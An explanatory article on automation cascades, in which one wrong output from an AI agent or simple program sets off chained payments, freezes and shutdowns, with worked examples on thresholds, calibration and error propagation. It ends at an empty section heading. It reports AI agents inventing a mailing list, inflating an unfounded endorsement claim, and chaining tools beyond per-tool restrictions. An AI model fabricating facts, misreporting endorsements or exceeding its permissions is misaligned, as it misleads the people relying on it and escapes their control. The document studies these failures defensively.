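# Automation cascades: how wrong AI outputs set off harmful financial and employment actions

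## What an automation cascade is

An automation cascade is a chain of automatic actions that starts from one wrong output and in which each step treats the previous one as correct. The output may come from an AI model or from a much simpler program, such as one that compares two databases and flags the differences. Companies and public agencies run much of their routine business through linked automatic systems. One program reads an invoice or scores an applicant, and another moves money or closes an account based on the result before anyone has checked it. Usually the output is right and the automation saves time. When the output is wrong, the damage often depends less on the size of the mistake than on what other systems do with it.

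A cascade has five stages. It begins with a *source error*, the first wrong output, such as a false fraud flag, a wrong price or a misread résumé. A *trigger* then turns that output into an *action*, such as a payment or a suspension. The trigger may be a rule, a threshold, a timer or a tool call (a command that an AI model sends to another program). The fourth stage is *spread*, in which other systems and organisations respond. Anything they do because of the original output is a *downstream action*, and each point where one system, agent or organisation passes its result to the next is a *hand-off*. The final stage, if the cascade reaches it, is *detection and repair*, in which someone notices the error, stops it and reverses what they still can.

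### An invented example

An imaginary company has $600,000 in the bank and uses an AI agent to read its invoices. (An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools.) A supplier bills $4,870.00, but the agent misplaces the decimal point and enters $487,000. This is the source error, and it has not yet cost the company any money.

The company's accounts software automatically pays every invoice from an approved supplier on its due date. It checks the supplier and the date but not the amount, so it pays the invoice on Friday night. The payment leaves $113,000 in the account. On Saturday the treasury software issues a cash-flow alert because the balance is below its $250,000 floor. Under the loan agreement, the alert also goes to the company's lender, whose software cuts the credit line. On Monday a payment to a different supplier fails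 for lack of funds. On Tuesday a bookkeeper finds the invoice and asks for the money back.

The alert on Saturday was accurate, because the company had only $113,000 left. Once the payment had gone out, checking the alert against the bank balance would have confirmed it, and only a comparison with the original invoice could expose the error. Getting the $487,000 back does not restore the credit line, because another organisation makes that decision under its own rules. It also does not undo the harm to the supplier who went unpaid on Monday. The bookkeeper has to trace each consequence in turn and may not know about all of them.

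### Wrong answers, outages and attacks

If someone asks a chatbot for an invoice total and it wrongly answers "$487,000", any harm depends on what that person does next, and someone who knows the supplier will probably notice the mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a wrong output from a single agent working alone, which is an isolated error, and one in a system of agents, which can start a chain that spreads silently and often grows in consequence at each step. But even a single agent can start a chain if it can take actions as well as answer questions. Qi, Li and colleagues point out in their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that an agent's intermediate plans and tool calls can themselves affect the outside world, so a minor early error can lead to high-impact actions.

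In an ordinary outage, a server goes down and people notice because the service is missing. Outages can also cascade. Engineers have long studied this in power grids, where the malfunction of one component can set off unwanted behaviour in the components that depend on it (Xing and Lin, 2025, *Looking Forward*). But in the invoice case, nothing malfunctioned after the first step. The payment rule, the treasury software and the lender's software all worked as designed, so an uptime monitor would have shown nothing wrong with the company's systems all weekend. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the general point that accidents can come from working components that interact in unsafe ways.

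The two can overlap. An outage can cause a source error, for instance when a program reads a missing bank feed as a balance of zero. Xing and Lin divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware up to agents. They expect faults to travel upward more often than downward because the upper layers depend on the lower ones.

An automation cascade can happen without an attacker who picks a target and changes tactics when a defence holds. From the second step onward, however, it can look identical to a deliberate attack. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and run automated responses that shut down services and cut off parts of the network. The resulting outage is the same whether the false alert was a hallucination, meaning false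 output that a language model generates as if it were fact, or was planted by an intruder.

Planted alerts and mistaken ones need different defences. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that no one altered it on the way, which helps against a planted alert. It does not help when an honest agent sends a mistaken alert, because the signature is still valid.

### Complexity and coupling

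The most influential explanation of why some wrong outputs spread and others do not comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow that predates modern AI. Perrow recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that the book began with a request for a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The book describes two properties of risky systems.

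*Interactive complexity* is the tendency of separate failures to combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand as they happen. *Tight coupling* is a connection between steps that leaves little time or slack to notice and stop an error. In a tightly coupled system, the process moves fast, no one can switch it off or isolate the failed part, and there is no other safe way to keep going.

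*Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, a review by Collins, quotes one of the book's cases, about an airliner at 35,000 feet over Iowa. A bundle of wires had chafed behind a coffee maker. Normally this would cause a small short circuit that a fuse would handle, but one wire touched the coffee maker, which fed a much larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off several other wires. A circuit breaker that should have cut the power failed to, although it worked in later tests. The warning lights stayed dark. Nobody had foreseen that the coffee maker could affect the braking system. The crew landed at night, overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust, and overran the runway.

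Interactive complexity predicts that automated workflows will behave in unexpected ways. A company can test its invoice reader, payment rule and treasury alert separately, find that each works, and still not know what they will do together. Extra safeguards may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that the usual precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. For example, tests of a new safety system contributed to the Chernobyl meltdown.

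Tight coupling instead predicts how far an error's effects will spread. Two workflows with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on how much slack there is between their steps. If the accounts software had notified the bookkeeper and waited two working days before making any payment above $50,000, the bookkeeper would have had time to correct the misplaced decimal point before the money was sent.

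The invoice case is tightly coupled but barely complex. Its steps run in sequence, and anyone who had diagrammed them could have seen the danger. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe, yet two or more failures interact and bring the system down. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he attributed to management failures. He said that tight coupling let failures cascade in the 2008 financial crisis, but that many people had seen them coming. Calling a cascade a normal accident implies that no reasonable care would have prevented it, so a company that lets software pay any amount to an approved supplier cannot use the term to avoid blame.

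Perrow concluded that some systems will have such accidents whatever their operators do, and that the most dangerous should not exist. Dulac and colleagues think this "overly pessimistic". As they read him, Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. They accept that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers did this, dividing the sky into sectors, limiting and controlling the hand-off of aircraft between them, and keeping planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

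Perrow came to favour something similar, a design of separate modules in which a failure in one does not bring down the next. Collins notes that the 1984 book does not dwell on loosening the coupling, and that this looks difficult in most of the systems it examines. It seems easier in office software than in a reactor, because a payment can usually wait a day, while a core that is losing its coolant needs immediate action.

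### Four kinds of automation

A *fixed rule* is an instruction that a person wrote in advance, such as one that pays approved suppliers on the due date. It does the same thing every time, and it goes wrong in cases its author did not foresee. *Data matching* compares records from two sources and flags differences, such as those between an invoice and its purchase order. It goes wrong when the records do not describe the same thing, such as when two people share a name or when one file covers a month and the other a year. A *predictive model* estimates something from past cases, such as the probability that an invoice is fraudulent. It will be wrong in some cases even when it works as designed, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an action.

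In all of these, a person decides the possible actions beforehand, whereas an AI agent's language model chooses the steps as it goes. Xing and Lin trace a historical sequence from rule-based systems through machine learning to today's agents, but the older kinds are still in use. The invoice chain, for example, has one agent and three fixed rules. Some of the best-documented cascades work by the same mechanism with only rules or data matching and no AI.

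Agents differ from fixed rules first in their freedom to choose actions. In many agents, the language model determines the order of the program's steps, according to OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. The degree of freedom ranges from hard-coded sequences to agents whose every decision depends on the conversation and the model's reasoning. An engineer can write down everything a wrong input might set off under a fixed rule, but for a free-running agent can list only the tools, not the sequences in which the agent might use them.

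AI agents also add hand-offs in natural language. A program can check the amount field in a payment file and reject an entry that is negative or above a limit, but a sentence such as "the unusual transfer has been reviewed and is legitimate" has no such field to check. In a case OWASP describes, one agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. OWASP calls this "cascading hallucinations". A single agent can repeat its own error in the same way if it stores a false statement in memory and later retrieves it as fact.

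Agents also tend to have broad permissions. They may inherit more access than they need from their user's account or from the credentials that connect them to other software. OWASP warns that an agent can get around the restrictions on individual tools by chaining several tools together. A misreading that would have stayed inside one program can then reach the ledger, the bank and the email system.

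However, an agent at the payment step might have investigated why a supplier who normally bills $5,000 had sent an invoice for half a million, which a fixed rule cannot do, and so ended the invoice cascade. Developers build agents that review their own output and correct mistakes. But OWASP lists this self-review among the ways a false statement can gain strength, since an agent that checks its work against its own earlier error will find that the two agree. Checking against an independent source, in this case the invoice itself, is much better than having the agent reread its own notes.

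### Cascading failures in OWASP's list

On 9 December 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical security risks in systems built on AI agents. The eighth entry is "Cascading Failures" (ASI08), in which a single fault "propagates across autonomous agents, compounding into system-wide harm", as quoted in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board. The fault may be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory.

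ASI08 covers both honest errors and attacks. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a security company's training page, likewise distinguishes the category by how a fault spreads, whatever its origin. ASI08 therefore overlaps with the other nine entries on OWASP's list, most of which describe how faults start. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented failures, applies the ASI08 code when a fault spreads beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". Of the 451 incidents it has sorted under OWASP's list, 350 carry more than one code.

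There was little public evidence behind the entry on cascading failures at launch. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) cited a named incident or exploit for six of the ten risks in their announcement of the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They cited none for cascading failures and wrote only that false signals had cascaded through automated pipelines.

ASI08 is also narrower than an automation cascade. The invoice case would fit the registry's rule, since the fault spreads from one workflow to others, but it fits OWASP's own wording poorly because only the first link in the chain is an agent. The registry marks another 36 incidents as outside the list's scope, mostly perception and planning failures in systems that do not use generative AI. A data-matching program that wrongly stops a family's benefits is also outside that scope, even if other agencies then act on the result.

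## How a wrong output becomes an action

A wrong output does no harm until a trigger, such as the payment rule in the invoice case, turns it into an action. Most triggers take one of four forms: a score that crosses a threshold, a mismatch between two databases, an AI agent's tool call, or a deadline that passes without a reply. Each reduces an uncertain output to a yes or no, and the next system usually receives only that answer.

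### What each trigger leaves out

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, explains that a fraud model typically gives each transaction a probability of fraud, which a threshold converts into a yes or no. If the threshold is 80%, a bank freezes accounts that score 81% or 99%, but not one that scores 79%. A later system that receives only the freeze cannot distinguish a borderline case from a near-certain one.

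Simple formulas lose information when their scores are turned into categories. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a risk profile for misuse of student grants. It added up points for a student's age and distance from their parents, then multiplied the sum by a factor for type of education. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk". The factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training and 1.0 for higher professional education, so two students with 70 points each would score 84 and 70 and fall into different risk categories. An official who saw only the category would not know that type of education had made the difference. Delivery platforms use the same kind of threshold when they cut off couriers for low ratings.

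When a mismatch between two records triggers an action, there is often no score, and the mismatch does not show which record is wrong, or whether either is. For example, the UK tax authority stopped child benefit for some families because travel records did not show their return from a trip, although they had come home. When there is no score, an agency can learn how often its mismatches are innocent only by investigating a sample.

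An AI agent's wrong output becomes an action when the agent calls a tool. In an example from *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason. If the agent goes ahead, it has to guess all three, and the payroll system receives a complete request with no sign that the values were guessed. A strict format helps only with values that do not fit it. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) traced 28% of 385 faults in agent software to mismatched data formats, such as model output that did not fit what another program required. But a format check would not catch the employee number of the wrong Sarah, because it would be in the correct format.

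Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers reward agents for guessing. Many benchmarks give full credit for a lucky guess, while an agent that stops to check may run out of steps and get no credit. They tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks in human resources and server management, each of which lacked some input, confirmation or permission. Without special instructions, the models stopped in 51% to 80% of these tasks. But models that stopped often did not always stop at the right time. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% of the hazardous tasks but completed only 29% of a smaller set in which the user had supplied everything it needed.

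A deadline can trigger an action even when no new information has arrived. An agency writes to someone it suspects and treats silence after, say, 30 days as an admission. People who have moved, are in hospital or cannot read the letter may all fail to reply, but the system records only that no answer came. The deadline also puts the burden of acting on the recipient. The benefit stops unless they respond, and someone whose letter went to an old address will not know to respond.

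### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.5% are fraudulent (the *base rate*). The bank's model catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 4,500 of the 5,000 fraudulent accounts and 19,900 of the 995,000 legitimate ones, which are its *false positives*. The model's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 4,500 out of 24,400, or about 18%.

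It is easy to read "wrongly flags 2%" as meaning that 2% of the flags are wrong. In fact 82% of them are, because legitimate accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of real cases that the model catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it flags:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same model therefore has a very different precision in different populations of 1,000,000 accounts:

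| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

The effect also appears in real data. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect phishing and spam. On a test set where about half the emails were malicious, its precision was 99.2%. When they cut the malicious share to 2%, which is closer to a real inbox, precision fell to 70.7% with the same kind of threshold. A buyer who sees only the balanced test result will expect far fewer false alarms than the model will produce.

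A model with low precision can still be useful. An account that the bank's model flags is about 37 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average account, and investigators who check the 24,400 flagged accounts instead of all million will still see 90% of the fraud. Low precision becomes harmful when a flag automatically freezes the account before an investigator checks it.

Adding a deadline does not solve this. Suppose the bank writes to all 24,400 customers, and 60% of the fraudsters and 25% of the innocent customers fail to reply. That leaves 2,700 fraudsters and 4,975 innocent people who did not reply. Not replying raises the probability of fraud from 18% to 35%, so it is evidence of fraud, but a rule that treats it as an admission would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of these people.

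### Where to set the threshold

How sure should the bank be before it freezes an account? Let *p* be the probability of fraud, C_FP the cost of freezing an innocent customer's account and C_FN the cost of missing a fraud, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Freezing the account does harm only if the customer is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the account open does harm only if there is fraud, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Freezing is the cheaper choice when

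(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule that also covers the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, which is 50% when they are equal.

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $450 on average, and a wrongful freeze costs it $50 in staff time. The threshold for freezing an account is then a fraud probability of 50 / (50 + 450), or 10%. If the bank cannot tell its flagged accounts apart, each has an 18% probability of fraud, so the bank freezes them all under this rule. The wrongful freezes cost the bank $995,000, and the correct ones save it about $2 million.

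If a wrongful freeze also costs the customer $1,300 on average, through a bounced rent payment, late fees and a missed shift, C_FP rises to $1,350 and the threshold to 1,350 / 1,800, or 75%. At 18%, the bank should freeze none of these accounts automatically, because the wrongful freezes would cause almost $27 million of harm to prevent $2 million of fraud. The model and its scores are the same in both calculations, and the first threshold was lower only because the bank left out customers' costs.

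Those costs are especially easy to miss in a cascade, because the landlord who did not get the rent and the employer who lost a worker for a day do not report their losses to the bank. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of applicants who may cheat. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations punishes severely and checks little, whereas a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less.

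Even a careful cost calculation can justify acting against someone who is probably innocent. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%. That may be reasonable if the customer can pay another way, but $20 far understates the harm to a traveller stranded without a working card.

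*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds manual review as a third option besides yes and no, and assumes that review is free of error. This gives two cut-offs, with review between them. In the example, if a review costs the bank $30, the bank should leave accounts below about 7% alone, whether or not it counts the customer's losses. If it counts only its own costs, it should freeze accounts automatically above 40%. If it includes the customer's losses, it should do so only above about 98%, and a person should review nearly everything in between.

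### Calibration

All of this assumes that a score of 80% means an 80% chance of fraud. A score is *calibrated* if it equals the share of cases with that score that are fraudulent. If the scores aren't calibrated, the bank may compute the right threshold and still freeze the wrong accounts.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that miscalibration causes harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Suppose accounts with a fraud score of 90% are actually fraudulent 40% of the time. A system that freezes accounts above a 75% threshold will wrongly freeze them, but if the threshold is 10%, freezing them is correct despite the error. Miscalibration can also cause missed cases. In a medical example in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), missing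 an illness is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for treatment is one-third. An overconfident model, which pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, gives patients with a 40% risk a score of 23%, so they go untreated.

Calibration can fail because the base rate has changed. Developers often train fraud models on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases, since real fraud is rare. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the scores, which is simplest in odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of fraud were 1 to 1 in the training sample, but they are 1 to 199 among the bank's accounts. The corrected odds are therefore 4 to 199, a probability of about 2%. This correction works only if fraudulent and legitimate accounts each look the same as they did in training. A bank that moves into a new country or starts serving younger customers needs to check its scores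 against new cases with known outcomes.

Stale data causes a similar problem. A score that relies on last year's address and income may be wrong now, even if it was right last year. Fraud also changes, and *AI Mismatches* (2025), which examines a commercial fraud detector for public benefits, notes that new schemes have features that the model's inputs do not capture.

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for what the model should predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' spending as a proxy for their need for care. Its scores were well calibrated for spending, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Past decisions can also distort recorded outcomes. If social workers helped a family and the children came to no harm, a model trained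 only on the outcome may classify similar families as low-risk, so that they don't get the help that worked.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models avoid this second mistake when they write the code for a predictive model. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six older models avoided it for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models avoided it in 23% of their child-welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. With explicit instructions, the success rate was 99% to 100%, so the models could write the fix but often did not recognize that the task required it. An analyst who does not know about the problem will not ask for the fix.

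Scores that are right on average may still be wrong for particular groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) rebuilt a lender's risk model without information on race or gender. The model's scores were accurate for men, but they slightly overstated the risk that women would default and tended to understate that risk for Black borrowers. A lender that applied one cut-off to everyone could therefore reject some women who were less likely to default than men it accepted. Moving the cut-off would not fix this, because the same score would still correspond to different risks for different groups.

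### How well language models judge their own certainty

A developer who uses a language model to make decisions can ask it for a confidence figure and set a threshold for that figure. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34% confidence and had a 10% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, reporting 81% confidence when they had a 92% chance of being right.

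Newer models still make confident mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked OpenAI's gpt-6-sol to judge whether texts contained various kinds of error. It reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. A rule that sent only answers below 90% confidence to a person would have missed most of the model's mistakes.

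Other recent results show better calibration. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of only about 7 percentage points for three recent Claude models, and about 16 points for jev, a model built specifically to return verdicts with probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that, among models of jev's type, overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on the model. A good result on one task is weak evidence about another, so a company needs to measure calibration on its own cases.

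Poorly calibrated scores can still put cases in a useful order. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports this for two small models on 31 datasets. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found something similar when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted which of 100 open mathematical conjectures it could settle. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it settled. An investigator can use such a ranking to decide which file to open first, but a bank cannot use it to determine whether an account has passed a 75% probability threshold.

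Sometimes the scores are too coarse for the threshold that a company wants. Bista and colleagues aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, but Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores in their tests, and the threshold they had tuned in advance flagged 4%. A stricter method reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of malicious emails caught fell from 94% to 88%. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, so many honest sessions had the highest score that the only threshold certain to block fewer than 1% of them would have blocked no sessions.

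Agents have to predict the outcome of a whole series of steps, and they do this badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models review finished attempts at 100 programming tasks. The models' average estimates of the chance of success ranged from 61% to 77%, but the true rates were 22% to 35%. Asking them to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

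An agent's confidence is also least useful while it is still working. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models report their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how well confidence separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence at the final step scored 0.85, but halfway through no measure scored above 0.60, partly because the agents often dropped one line of search and began another. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting the task if it is low. That suits research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power, but restarting does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

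## How errors spread through chains of systems and agents

When an agent makes a wrong payment, the harm depends on how many later steps rely on that payment and how many of the resulting errors someone catches. Two simple models show how these numbers combine: a chain, in which each step passes its result to one other step, and a branching process, in which one wrong action can set off several more.

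### Errors along a chain

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step has a 2% chance of going wrong. All 20 steps go right with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of runs contain at least one error. If checks catch half the errors, and someone corrects them before the next step begins, the effective error rate is 1% per step and the share of spoiled runs falls to about 18%. In general, for *n* steps with an error rate of *p* and checks that catch a share *c* of the errors:

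share of runs spoiled = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per step, this gives:

| Steps | No checks | Checks catch half | Checks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 18% |

For 95% of 20-step runs to succeed without any checks, the error rate would have to be about 0.26% per step.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that errors are independent, that one uncaught error spoils the whole run, and that checks never damage correct work. It also applies to agents working in parallel if one bad part ruins the combined result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions for a central agent that reviews the other agents' work and catches a fixed share of their errors.

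Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. A misspelled street name on an invoice may not affect the payment, and a later step can sometimes correct an earlier error. However, assuming a constant detection rate may be optimistic. Shah and colleagues found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the causes of faults in agent software.

### Errors that branch

The payment in the invoice case had two direct consequences. It triggered the cash-flow alert and left too little money for another supplier. Let *k* be the *fan-out*, here the number of further wrong actions that each wrong action would set off, and let *c* be the share of these that checks catch before they take effect. Each uncaught wrong action then leads to k(1 − c) more on average. If k(1 − c) is above 1, the expected number of wrong actions grows with every round, and if it is below 1, the cascade dies out.

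With *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.5, each wrong action leads to 1.5 more on average. One error becomes 1.5 in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth, for a total of about 171. With *c* = 0.8, each wrong action leads to only 0.6 more, and the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, no matter how many rounds follow. To make a cascade die out, checks must catch more than two-thirds of errors when the fan-out is three and more than 90% when it is ten. A company can also lower the fan-out. If checks catch half the errors, a cascade dies out as long as each wrong action would set off fewer than two others before checks.

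These are averages, and individual cascades vary a lot. Even with *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.5, about 24% of cascades stop because the checks happen to catch every branch. So a company that has seen a few errors stop spreading can't conclude that its checks are good enough.

The branching model counts rounds without specifying how long each one takes. Ten rounds might take seconds between programs and months between offices that send each other letters. In a tightly coupled system, most of the damage can happen before anyone can step in and raise *c*. The model also assumes an endless supply of new systems to affect, whereas a real cascade eventually runs out of accounts to freeze or services to stop.

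### When errors are not independent

Errors often cluster in hard cases, which makes failed runs rarer than the chain formula predicts but makes partial checking much less useful. Suppose the 2% average error rate comes entirely from one run in ten, in which the agent meets an unfamiliar type of document and gets 20% of its steps wrong. About 10% of 20-step runs then go wrong, instead of 33%, but those runs contain four errors each on average. Checks that catch half the errors therefore reduce the share of failed runs only from 9.9% to 8.8%.

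Several models or checks can also make errors on the same cases, called *correlated errors*, so that one does not catch the other's. Two independent checks that each catch half the errors together catch three-quarters of them, which leaves 9.5% of 20-step runs spoiled in the original example. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the figure stays at 18%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer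 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A company that buys the two best models from rival developers may therefore find their errors less independent than it expects.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss. If the second model gets half of the first one's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, comparing the two answers would miss 30% of the first model's errors. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently answered wrongly, and found that nearly all the models agreed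 in some cases because the test was flawed.

Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded other models against strong models' answers. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company as the grader, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. Xing and Lin recommend checking conclusions with different, independent mechanisms. In the invoice case, this could mean checking against a purchase order instead of using a second language model.

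### Why agents pass errors on

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, lists three risk factors for cascades among agents: hand-offs in natural language, shared base models, and the lack of a check against the overall task.

Natural language makes it easy to pass on an incomplete or mistaken result that looks acceptable. In an example from *Risks and Controls*, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request as a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and class of travel, gaps that a form with required fields would have exposed. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

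Agents that share a base model, training or prompts tend to share blind spots, so the receiving agent is less likely to notice the sender's mistake. Discussion can make this worse because developers train language models to be agreeable, which can lead the models to adopt the majority's answer. Each agent that does so makes the answer look even better supported to the next.

When nothing checks the combined result, it can be wrong even though every agent completed its own part correctly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to single agents and to teams of nine. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The program was supposed to catch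 at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between catching cases and limiting cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about 5 for two less capable models. The teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, discover that it would harm patients, and try to fix the harm after discovering it. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

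Treating fewer patients served the cost goal, so not all the low scores were mistakes. But single agents with the same model and the same conflicting goals chose a safer balance. Results also varied by task. On a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Reduced testing and fixing was a weaker explanation for the gap on that task. A company therefore can't use a team's good result on one job to predict how it will do on another. All the models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

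### The mailing list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Agents from several companies work together, each with its own computer and memory, and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet responded by creating an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

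All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. The main harm was wasted time, and 23 people still came to the event.

The file looked like independent evidence for o3's invention. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, every agent that came across the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to accept o3's claims and save them to memory as facts. This made the error harder to remove, because correcting o3 alone would have left the false claim in the shared files and the other agents' notes.

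The group included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so mixing models did not prevent the cascade. *Risks and Controls* says the cascade ended because a person stepped in, but AI Digest, which ran the experiment, says the agents finally gave up and recognised that there was no list.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later case in which a claim grew as it spread and also reached outsiders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed without basis that an outside organisation had endorsed the agents' software tool. Over dozens of emails, this became a statement that the charity Heifer International had "validated" the tool and was "deploying" it globally. Claude Opus's memory contained both Sonnet's claim and a note of the rejection, which was enough to catch the error, but Opus did not compare the two.

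### Whether extra agents catch errors

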